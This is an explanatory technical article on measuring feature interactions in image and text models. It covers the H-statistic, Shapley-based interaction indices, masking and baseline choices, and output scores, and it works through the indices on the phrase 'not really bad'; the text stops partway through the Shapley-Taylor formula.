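# Feature-interaction explanations for image and text models

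## What a feature interaction is and why methods for tables fail on pixels and tokens

A feature interaction is the part of a machine-learning model's output that depends on several features jointly and cannot be reproduced by adding up a separate effect for each one. A feature is one input variable, such as the size of a house, the age of a driver or a word in a film review. Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In a review, for example, "good" counts against the film when "not" comes before it. In a photograph, the pieces that show a dog's ears, eyes and nose support the label "dog" in combination. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) uses both examples.

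The idea is much older than neural networks. Researchers at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England were running factorial experiments, which try every combination of treatments, in the 1840s. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that no other kind of experiment could reveal interactions. Most of the tools that followed assume data in a table, with one row per case and a modest number of named columns. Images and text do not come in that form, and the tools fail on them.

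### House prices with and without an interaction

Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* opens its chapter *Feature Interaction* with a model that predicts house prices from two features, location and size. The chapter gives two tables of predictions, which differ in one cell.

| Location | Size | Price, no interaction | Price, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
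| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In the first version, every price is the sum of a base of 150,000, plus 100,000 if the house is big and 50,000 if the location is good. In the second version, the same sum gives 300,000 for the big house in the good location, but the model predicts 400,000. The extra 100,000 can't be attributed to either feature alone because the model adds it only when the house is big and the location is good.

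The interaction is the price with both advantages, minus the two prices with one advantage each, plus the price with neither: 400,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 100,000. In the first version, the same calculation gives zero. Much of what the methods for images and text compute is some form of this difference of differences.

The general definition covers any number of features. As Tsang and colleagues state it, a function *f* contains an interaction among a set of features *I* if it is impossible to write *f* as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set:

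$$f(\mathbf{x}) \neq \sum_{i \in I} f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ means all the features except feature *i*. The order of an interaction is the number of features in the set, so a pair has order two. Features can interact without being multiplied together. For example, sin(*x*₁ + *x*₂) contains an interaction because it can't be written as a function of *x*₁ plus a function of *x*₂.

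### The H-statistic

A real model rarely has only four possible inputs, so one needs a way to ask about two columns while the others vary. The usual device is partial dependence, the average prediction when one fixes some features and lets the rest take the values they have in the data. To find the partial dependence on "big" in a table of 1,000 houses, one sets the size column to "big" in all 1,000 rows, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on every row and averages the results. For a set of features *S*, with *C* standing for all the others,

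$$PD_S(\mathbf{x}_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\big(\mathbf{x}_S,\ \mathbf{x}_C^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\hat f$ is the model, *n* the number of rows and $\mathbf{x}_C^{(i)}$ the values of the other features in row *i*.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, built their measure of interaction on this quantity. Shift every partial dependence function so that its mean is zero. If features *j* and *k* do not interact, their joint partial dependence is then exactly the sum of the two single ones. The H-statistic measures how far the model departs from that. For row *i* of the data, let $J_i$ be the joint partial dependence at that row's values of the two features, and let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the single partial dependences of *j* and of *k* at the same values. Then

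$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (J_i - A_i - B_i)^2}{\sum_i J_i^2}$$

H² is the share of the joint effect's variance that the two single effects do not capture, so it is zero when the features do not interact.

H² can be calculated for the second house-price table if we assume the data contain equal numbers of the four kinds of house. The mean price is 250,000, and the four prices lie 150,000 above it, 50,000 below it, exactly on it and 100,000 below it. On average, size moves the price 75,000 above or below the mean, and location moves it 50,000. Subtracting both effects leaves 25,000, positive or negative, in each cell, so H² is 1/14, or about 7%. That may look small for a bonus of 100,000 because averaging credits most of the bonus to size and location separately, since it raises the average price of both big houses and houses in good locations. The interaction is 100,000 when measured from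 a small house in a bad location, but 25,000 per cell when measured from the average house. The choice of comparison point matters just as much for images and text.

The statistic is still practical for small tables. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports it for a neural network with four inputs, which has only six pairs. The values of H range from 0.04 to 0.18, so each squared value is below 5%, and the paper concludes that the network's output is close to a sum of single-variable effects.

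Larger tables expose two weaknesses, the first of which is the amount of computation. The sum runs over *n* rows, and each partial dependence value in it is an average over *n* predictions. *Feature Interaction* gives a worst case of 2*n*² model calls for one pair of features (computing all three terms from scratch takes 3*n*²). With 1,000 rows, that is at least two million calls per pair. Using a sample of the rows reduces the number of calls but makes the result unstable from run to run.

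The other weakness of H² is its denominator. A pair of features that hardly affects the output can get a high H² if its small effect is non-additive. Friedman and Popescu themselves warned that the statistic tests whether an interaction is present and does not necessarily reflect its importance. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) measured the effect of this weakness on artificial data with known interacting pairs. When they ranked all pairs by H², the share of true pairs that appeared in the top 15 was 0.48. When they ranked by the numerator alone, on the same fitted models, it rose to 0.88. Of the false pairs in the H² top 15, 88% consisted of two features that had no effect on the outcome.

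### Global and local explanations

Partial dependence and the H-statistic are global explanations, which describe how a model behaves on average over a dataset. A local explanation explains one prediction, such as why a classifier labelled a particular photograph "dog".

Averaging over cases can hide an interaction. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated an outcome in which a feature *X*₂ has a slope of −6 when another feature *X*₃ is negative and +6 otherwise. The partial dependence curve of *X*₂ for a model trained on these data is almost flat, even though *X*₂ matters a good deal in every case. The H-statistic for *X*₂ and *X*₃ would detect the interaction, but only if someone thought to test that pair.

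The best-known local method comes from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among cooperating players, treats the features of one input as the players and the model's prediction as the payout. It needs a value function *v*, which gives the model's score when only the features in a set *S* are present and something else stands in for the others. With *p* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

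$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* joins the features already present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before *i* in a random order. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* describes the features as entering a room one at a time in random order, with each feature's value being the average change in the prediction when it enters. The values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with no features present. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal values, a feature that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. No other way of assigning values has all four properties, which is why later attempts to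 score pairs and larger sets start from this formula.

The Shapley value splits the interaction between size and location equally between the two features. Consider the big house in the good location, compared with a small house in a bad location. If size is added first, it raises the price from 150,000 to 250,000; if it is added second, from 200,000 to 400,000. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 150,000. Location raises the price by 50,000 if added first and 150,000 if added second, so its value is 100,000. The two values add up to the full price difference of 250,000, but they don't reveal the interaction, because a purely additive model in which size adds 150,000 and location adds 100,000 would produce the same values.

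An explanation like this, which scores each input but not combinations of inputs, is called a first-order attribution. Most popular explanation methods produce this type. Tsang and colleagues point out that three of them don't consider the shared importance of two or more features: LIME, which fits a linear model around one input; SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values; and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Recovering the lost 100,000 requires an interaction index, a rule that also assigns scores to sets of features. Indices that extend the Shapley value now form the largest group of local methods for interactions, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026).

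### Why pixels and tokens are not columns

The formulas above would mean very little if applied to individual pixels or tokens, although every one could still be computed in principle. An image would become a very wide table with one column for each pixel position, and a text model's input would have one column for each token position. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which the model's software splits its input.

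A column in a table keeps its meaning from row to row. In a table of houses, "size" is the size of the house in every row, so it makes sense to ask what happens on average when size changes. But the pixel 100 rows down and 80 across may show a dog's ear in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next, and the seventh token may be "good" in one review and "the" in another. To compute a partial dependence for the seventh token, we would have to replace the seventh token of every review in the dataset with "good" and average the resulting scores. That average doesn't measure any property of the word "good", because the word's effect depends on its neighbours and hardly at all on its being seventh.

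The averaging also assumes that one can change a feature independently of the others, which can fail even for tables. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that uses height and weight. If we fix height at two metres and let weight take every value in the data, some of the averaged predictions are for two-metre people who weigh less than 50 kilograms. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) calls partial dependence unreliable where features are highly correlated. Correlation can also affect the model itself. Friedman and Popescu observed that when inputs are strongly correlated, even an accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the relationship it approximates, because a curved effect of one variable fits the data about as well as a joint effect of that variable and its near-copy.

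Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical almost everywhere. Copying two pixels from one picture into others therefore leaves two stray dots in each, while copying a whole region produces a collage. The model's scores for such pictures are weak evidence of how it handles photographs.

*DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) adapts permutation importance, a global method for tables, to images. Permutation importance shuffles one column of a table and records how much the model's accuracy falls. Shuffling pixels does not shuffle the chairs in a set of photographs, so *DEPICT* shuffles the word "chair" among the captions and has an image generator draw new pictures from the altered captions. On artificial images of coloured shapes, its importance scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true weights in the model, against 0.73 for LIME. The method turns images back into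 a table whose columns are concepts. This requires a list of concepts in advance, a caption for each image, and a generator good enough that the model classifies the generated pictures about as well as real ones. Even with these, the method scores concepts one at a time and does not measure interactions between them.

Images also have far more features than tables. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input format for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs, while the largest tables in Gao and Sun's experiments had 50 columns and 1,225 pairs. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) calculate in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* that the exact Shapley value would require 2^50,176 model calls for a single image. Almost any two pixels also resemble the irrelevant pairs for which H² gave misleading results in Gao and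 Sun's experiments, because changing two pixels barely changes the output and H² would then be a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

Grouping pixels reduces the number of inputs and pairs. Many current image models already divide a 224 by 224 picture into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches and 19,110 pairs. Grouping also makes the explanation more readable, since a single pixel means nothing to a person, as Sevillano-García and colleagues note. The groups can also be superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels. Each group becomes an input unit that a method keeps or removes as a whole. For text, the units may be tokens, words or sentences.

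Even 19,110 pairs are too many for the H-statistic. For a dataset of 1,000 images, it needs two million model calls per pair, or 38 billion in total. Explaining one image at a time takes far fewer calls. The house-price subtraction now takes the score of the intact image, subtracts the scores with one patch or the other removed, and adds back the score with both removed. Covering all pairs takes one call for the intact image, 196 with a single patch missing and 19,110 with two missing, for a total of 19,307. Working with a single image also avoids the question of what a pixel position means across photographs.

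Those 19,307 calls test each pair only with all the other patches present. The same two patches may interact differently when some of the others are removed, and there are 2^196 ways, or about 10^59, to choose which of the 196 patches to keep. Interaction indices differ mainly in how they weight these cases, and estimating them from a feasible number of calls is a separate problem.

The alternative to removing units is to differentiate the model. Friedman and Popescu also defined an interaction between two numeric variables by the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 F/\partial x_j\,\partial x_k$, which measures how fast the slope in one variable changes as the other changes. The two variables interact if the expected square of this derivative is above zero. One can compute such derivatives for a neural network at a particular input without blacking anything out, but this requires access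 to the model's internals, whereas removal requires only its outputs.

Both routes need a single number to track. For a classifier, this is often the logit of a class, the raw score the network computes before converting all the class scores into probabilities. The removal route also requires choosing pixel values to replace the missing patch, because a network that takes 196 patches cannot run on 195 unless its design allows for gaps. The interaction one finds depends partly on those values.

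## Choosing input units, masks and an output score

Computing an interaction requires turning the model and its input into a value function, which takes a mask (a choice of which input units to keep) and returns one number. Defining this function means choosing how to divide the input into units, what to replace removed units with, and which output to record. These choices do not alter the model, but each can change the size of an interaction, reverse its sign or make it disappear.

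### Input units

Superpixels for images usually come from an algorithm called SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). As Avelar, Tavares and Lamb (2026) explain in *Is an Image Also Worth 16x16=256 Superpixels?*, SLIC starts from a chosen number of cluster centres, each with a colour and a position. It repeatedly assigns every pixel to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its pixels. The distance measure combines distance in colour with distance in the picture, and the user sets the balance. SLIC compares each centre only with pixels in a square window around it, which keeps the superpixels compact.

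An image can be divided into superpixels, whose borders follow the image content, or into fixed patches on a grid. Patches suit a vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, because removing one removes exactly one item of the model's input. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) object to both units because a superpixel may split one structure or merge several, and a grid ignores the content. The units can instead come from Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts, but the explanation then depends on a second network.

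MorphoSHAP gets its units from the Tree of Shapes, a decomposition that thresholds the picture at each brightness level, collects the connected dark and bright regions, and fills their holes. Any two shapes are either separate or nested. Each shape receives one of eight size classes and a label such as "circle" or "elongated". A small circle means the same thing in every picture, so one can add up explanations over a dataset, which superpixels don't allow. On 493 traffic signs of known shape, the better of two labelling methods recovered the right shape 74% of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to do worse where a model relies on fine texture.

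MorphoSHAP computes only first-order Shapley values, and its nested units would distort interaction values. Its masks keep a pixel if any shape containing that pixel is present, so if one unit is an eye and another is its pupil, removing the pupil changes nothing while the eye is present. If the pupil on its own raises the score by 1, the house-price subtraction gives an interaction of −1 between pupil and eye for any model, because the units overlap. MorphoSHAP limits the problem by discarding shapes that overlap earlier ones by more than half.

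The size of the units matters as much as their outline. In *SVARM-IQ*, Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) checked an estimator against exact interaction values, which take one model call for every possible mask. Their vision transformer takes 144 patches of 32 by 32 pixels as input, so they merged the patches into 16 squares of three by three patches or 9 squares of four by four, and switched all the patches in a square on or off together. They used 14 superpixels for a convolutional network and 14 words for film reviews.

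| Units | Pairs | Possible masks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 merged squares | 36 | 512 |
| 14 superpixels or words | 91 | 16,384 |
| 16 merged squares | 120 | 65,536 |
| 144 patches | 10,296 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

One picture shows two Labradors. Each of its 16 squares received a positive individual score. Squares with different parts of a face, such as eyes and teeth, interacted positively, while squares that each contained an eye interacted negatively.

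Merging hides interactions within a square. If the eyes and the teeth had fallen into the same square, their interaction would have become part of that square's own score. Merging can also cancel interactions between squares. If one patch interacts with a distant patch by +1, and its neighbour interacts with the same distant patch by −1, merging the two neighbours gives an interaction of zero.

Fine units have drawbacks besides needing more masks. A dog's face may cover a dozen small patches, so a relation between two larger squares becomes a high-order interaction among many patches. Removing any single patch may also change little because its neighbours carry similar information. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured the trade-off for first-order scores by restoring shapes in order of importance and averaging the class score over the steps. Four size classes gave 0.737, the standard eight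 gave 0.875, and eight with logarithmic spacing gave 0.898 but took about two and a half times as long.

For text, the task usually suggests the unit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used words for film reviews and for reading questions that require counting or adding, and sentences for questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles. When a system retrieves documents and answers from them, each document can be a unit. One of the film reviews in *SPEX* contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". With words as units, "never" and "fails" interact, because they express praise only in combination. With sentences as units, the explanation doesn't show this interaction, because its effect is part of the sentence's own score. Tokens can be too small a unit. When the software splits a rare word into pieces, some of the strongest interactions may be between those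 pieces.

### What replaces a removed unit

A masked image region can be replaced with black, the mean colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the region, or plausible content from a generative model (inpainting). None of these is neutral; for example, black squares add edges that were not in the picture, and blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes and colours. With a vision transformer, one can instead drop a patch's token and run the network on the shorter sequence. A convolutional network cannot do this because it slides its filters over a complete rectangle of pixels.

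*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) lists three ways to mask a token in text: deleting it, setting the attention to it to zero so that none of its content passes through the network, or replacing it with the mask token used to pretrain models such as BERT. Some methods instead replace it with the padding token, which normally fills out short inputs.

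Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word and makes the words on either side adjacent. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting "is" raised the attention between two of the remaining words to 0.12, while replacing it with an unknown-word token raised it to only 0.08. The same paper avoids the mask token because the model has learned to fill it with a word that fits the context. Masking "not" may therefore remove only part of its effect.

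The choice of mask seems to matter less for some generative models. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compares zero attention with random replacement tokens. Both gave nearly the same faithfulness scores for Mistral 7B, but random tokens did slightly worse for GPT-2. The ranking of explanation methods stayed the same.

### How masked inputs create false interactions

A photograph with half its patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classifies such images. Its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of the image masked, most of its predictions had little relation to the original class. When they instead dropped the tokens for the masked patches from a vision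 transformer's input, it mostly predicted the original class or a related one.

Masking can therefore create false interactions. For example, a photograph of a dog might contain two patches of empty sky. The logit for "dog" might be 5 for the intact photograph and 4.9 with only one of the patches blacked out. If blacking out both makes the squares start to resemble a crossword, the logit might fall to 4. The interaction would then be 5 − 4.9 − 4.9 + 4 = −0.8, although neither patch held any evidence about the dog.

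Heavily masked inputs are hard to avoid. More than 99% of the possible masks for an image with 196 patches remove between 40% and 60% of the patches, so an index that weights every mask equally depends almost entirely on heavily masked images.

To test how much the fill colour matters, Jain and colleagues also explained the same predictions with LIME using eight colours and compared the top-scoring regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. Dropping tokens gives perfect agreement, but only because no colour is involved. Better evidence for dropping tokens comes from removing the regions LIME ranked highest. On the transformer, this changed the prediction faster when the ranking came from the model's own explanation than when it came from a random explanation or one made for another model. On the ResNet, all the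 rankings changed the prediction at about the same rate.

Using a transformer does not prevent masking from biasing predictions if patches are blacked out. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. They found that the bias grows as more of the image is masked.

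Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, measured how the replacement for masked regions affects interactions. They divided 20 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) into 8 by 8 grids and masked random cells. They then added up the absolute strengths of all interactions in the masked image, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A good replacement gives a low ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the masked image has more interaction than the original.

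| Replacement | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Samples that depend on the rest of the image | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

No simple replacement is good on both datasets, and the mean value is the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on the other. The learned baseline has a built-in advantage because Ren and colleagues trained it to make low-order interactions small.

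Their worked example needs no unusual images. Let the model be *f*(*p*, *q*) = (*p* − 2)(*q* − 3), with input *p* = 3 and *q* = 4, so that the output is 1. If the baselines are 2 and 3, the output is zero whenever either input is missing, and the whole score is one interaction of 1. Now set both baselines to 1:

| Present | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2 |
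| *p* only | 0 | −2 |
| *q* only | 0 | −1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| interaction | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 |

The interaction is six times as large, and *p* and *q* gain separate effects of −4 and −3, even though the model and the input have not changed. Ren and colleagues prove that in a product like this one, *m* wrong baselines can split a single interaction into as many as 2^*m* terms.

The right baselines are obvious in this formula, but nobody knows them for a photograph. Ren and colleagues propose choosing the baselines that leave the fewest strong interactions, on grounds of simplicity. Their procedure recovered about 98% of the correct baselines on artificial functions where these were known. But using this rule to measure how much interaction a real model contains is partly circular, because it favours whichever baselines show the least interaction.

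One could also reply that none of these interactions is false, since the trained model does give those scores to those masked inputs. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this but object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a label by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then compares the word's score with the score for the mask token alone, an input that never appeared in the labelled data. Factors such as the random starting weights largely determine the mask token's score, so they also affect the explanation.

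As a remedy, Hase and colleagues trained models on masked inputs. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and this training made the models far more robust to masking than any choice of replacement did. Jain and colleagues also found that retraining a ResNet with half the patches missing reduces the bias. Both remedies require access to the training process, and the resulting explanations apply to the retrained model, which may not be the one in use.

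Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They fit a linear map from the logits of masked inputs to new logits that better match the model's predictions on the intact inputs. In their tests on medical data, this improved LIME and SHAP explanations, both of which are first-order. They recommend fitting a separate map for each share of the input masked, so the correction depends on how many units are missing. This can make every pair of units interact, even when their effects on the original logits are purely additive. A single linear map cannot create interactions among such units.

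### Averaging over plausible replacements

PredDiff, short for prediction difference analysis, avoids choosing one replacement. It fills the gap many times with content that could plausibly have been there and averages the model's outputs. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, extended it to interactions. If *x* is the part of the input that stays and *Y* the possible content of the removed unit, the score without that unit is

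$$m_Y = \int f(x, Y)\,p(Y \mid x)\,dY$$

where *p*(*Y* | *x*) is the probability of each content given the rest. In practice, a second model supplies samples. The interaction of two units is the house-price subtraction again, with these averages as the scores for the masked inputs. (For images, Blücher and colleagues plot this quantity with the opposite sign.) *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) applies the same averaging to single words, using a masked language model to say which replacements are likely.

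Realistic replacements can also produce false interactions. Suppose two neighbouring patches have identical content, and a model adds 2 to its score for each. If one patch is missing, a good inpainting model copies it from the other, and the score stays at 4. If both are missing, there is nothing to copy, and the score might fall to 0. The computed interaction is then 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, which reflects the similarity of the patches even though the model has no interaction between them.

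PredDiff prevents this by sampling the content of one unit without looking at the other, even when the other is present. As a result, some of the filled-in pictures are slightly unrealistic where the two units don't match. Blücher and colleagues show that, with context-dependent replacements, Shapley-based interaction indices also have the problem PredDiff prevents, because they combine scores from many contexts. Making these indices consistent requires replacements that ignore the context, which produce unnatural images.

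PredDiff tests each pair of units only with all other units present, so the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of pairs tested. Blücher and colleagues applied it to SLIC superpixels in photographs of birds. In five randomly chosen pictures, the largest interactions were between superpixels that were also important individually, and randomly chosen superpixels interacted weakly. They did not settle how much the results depend on the model that fills in the removed superpixels.

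### The output score

Classifiers offer at least three scores: the logit, the probability and the logarithm of the probability. Take a classifier with two classes, whose logit *z* becomes a probability through 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The logit is 0 with neither of two units present, and each unit adds 2. In the logit they do not interact, since 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 with neither unit, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both, and 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28. The second unit adds less because the probability is already close to 1. The starting point decides even the sign:

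| Logit with neither unit | Probability with neither, one, both | Interaction in the logit | Interaction in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 |

This affects how to interpret the Labrador example, because Kolpaczki and colleagues used the predicted probability as the score. They read the negative interactions between eyes as redundancy, meaning that once one pair of eyes is visible, another adds little. That may be right, but eyes that contributed independently to the logit could produce the same negative values. Independent contributions could also produce the positive interactions between eyes and teeth when masks leave the probability low. Recomputing the interactions with the logit as the score would help distinguish these explanations.

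Kang and colleagues use the logit for classification, and so does MorphoSHAP by default. However, with many classes, adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an interaction in one logit may have no effect on the prediction. The log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), avoid this problem, and Ren and colleagues use them in one of their procedures for learning baselines.

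Blücher and colleagues argue for using the log-probability. By their definition, two units do not interact if they are independent given the class. They show that the interaction in the log-probability is then zero, provided the replacements for the two units are also independent, and that this does not hold for probabilities or log-odds. Their definition conflicts with additivity in the logit. In the first row of the table, the interaction in the natural log-probability is −0.46. It would be zero only if the probability with both units were 0.5 × (0.881/0.5)² = 1.55, which is impossible.

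Generated text has no fixed list of classes, so the usual method is to keep the answer the model gave to the intact prompt and measure how likely that answer remains under each mask. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity. For an answer of *T* tokens this is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\,x_S\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the *t*-th token of the original answer and $x_S$ the prompt with only the units in *S* left. If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its total log-probability is −1.02 and the score is −0.34. Since the answer is fixed, dividing by *T* only rescales the interactions, and the total log-probability would rank them identically. The perplexity itself (here 1.41) or the plain probability of the answer (0.36) would not, because each is an exponential of the sum and turns additive effects into interactions,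 as the probability did for the classifier.

The average covers every token of the answer, so explaining one date in a long sentence requires scoring only the date's tokens. A low score also doesn't show what the model would write instead. Masking one document may lead the model to reword the same answer, and masking another may lead it to a wrong answer, yet both can lower the probability of the original wording by the same amount. Kang and colleagues mention text-embedding similarity as an alternative, which compares the meaning of a newly generated answer with that of the original.

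## Interaction indices worked out on one phrase

Once someone has chosen the input units, the replacement and the output score, the value function for a short phrase is a list of numbers. This example uses the phrase "not really bad" and an imaginary sentiment model that scores praise as positive and criticism as negative. The three words can be masked in eight ways, and the eight invented scores below are enough to compute every index by hand.

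| Words kept | Score | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| really | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −4 | −4 |
| not, really | −1 | 0 |
| not, bad | 3 | 8 |
| really, bad | −6 | −2 |
| not, really, bad | 4 | 3 |

### What the Shapley values hide

The Shapley value of "not" is its average effect on the score over the six orders in which the words can enter. It enters first in two orders (−1 each), after "really" alone in one (−1), after "bad" alone in one (+7), and last in two (+10 each). The average is (−2 − 1 + 7 + 20)/6 = 4. The same calculation gives 0 for "really" and (−8 + 4 − 6 + 10)/6 = 0 for "bad".

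The three values add up to 4, the score of the whole phrase, as they must. The score ranges from −6 to 4 when "bad" is present, but only from −1 to 0 when it is absent. Yet the values make "bad" look irrelevant and "not" look like a word of praise.

### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficient of a set of units is what remains of the set's score after subtracting the coefficients of all its smaller subsets. As a single formula,

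$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The coefficient for "not" and "bad" is 3 − (−1) − (−4) + 0 = 8, using the same subtraction as in the house-price example. The coefficients for the single words and pairs add up to −1 + 0 − 4 + 0 + 8 − 2 = 1. The full phrase scores 4, so the coefficient for all three words together is 4 − 1 = 3. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends.

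The score of any mask is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets it contains. "Really bad", for instance, scores 0 − 4 − 2 = −6. The coefficients also explain the misleading Shapley values. A unit's Shapley value is its own coefficient plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to: half of each pair, a third of each triple, and so on (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*). For "bad", this gives −4 + 8/2 − 2/2 + 3/3 = 0. The word takes part in every nonzero interaction in the phrase, and its shares add up to 4, which cancels its own coefficient of −4.

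Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, describe the Möbius transform as a principled way to separate pure interactions. One drawback as an explanation is that it has a coefficient for every mask, so a 20-word review has more than a million. Another is that the coefficient of a small set depends only on nearly empty inputs. The coefficient of 8 for "not" and "bad" comes from four masks, none of which contains "really". In a photograph, a pair's coefficient would come from images with at most two patches visible, which are about as far from the training data as masking can go.

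### Averaging over contexts

The subtraction for a pair can also start from a context *T* of words that are already present:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

This is the discrete derivative, and larger sets have a version with the same alternating signs. For "not" and "bad", it is 8 when "really" is absent and 4 − (−1) − (−6) + 0 = 11 when "really" is present. The difference is 3, the coefficient of the triple. For "not" and "really", the derivative is 0 without the third word and 3 with it. For "really" and "bad", it is −2 without the third word and 1 with it.

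Many interaction indices are weighted averages of these derivatives over contexts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a common form for them and an equivalent form in which a set's score is its own Möbius coefficient plus a share of the coefficient of every larger set containing it. On this phrase, the pairs' scores therefore differ between indices only in how much of the triple's coefficient of 3 they include. The single words' scores also differ in how much of the pairs' coefficients they include.

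Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, gave two of these indices their axiomatic basis. With *p* units in all, the Shapley interaction index is

$$I^{\text{Sh}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-|S|)!}{(p-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S(T)$$

where *N* is the set of all units. The weights have a simple origin. Glue the words of *S* together into one artificial unit, put the units in random order, and compute the derivative with whatever comes before the glued unit as the context. "Really" comes before "not+bad" half the time, so the pair scores (8 + 11)/2 = 9.5. Equivalently, it scores 8 plus half of the triple's 3.

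The Banzhaf interaction index weights all contexts equally:

$$I^{\text{Bz}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,p-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S(T)$$

The Banzhaf index works like a coin toss for each of the other units, which decides whether that unit is included. Each pair leaves only one other word, which gives two contexts, so the pairs' scores are the same as before. The single words have Banzhaf values of 3.75, −0.25 and −0.25, instead of 4, 0 and 0.

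Neither index produces scores that add up to the model's output, which is 4 for this phrase. The single-word scores of the Shapley interaction index are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to 4. Adding the pair scores (9.5, 1.5 and −0.5) brings the total to 14.5. The Banzhaf total is 13.75.

### Indices that add up to the output

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, set out to repair this. Their index takes a maximum order *k*, the size of the largest set it will score. Sets smaller than *k* simply receive their Möbius coefficients. Sets of size *k* also absorb everything of higher order:

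$$I^{\text{ST}}_k(S)=\frac{k}{p}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{p-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_S(T)\qquad\text{for }|S|=k$$

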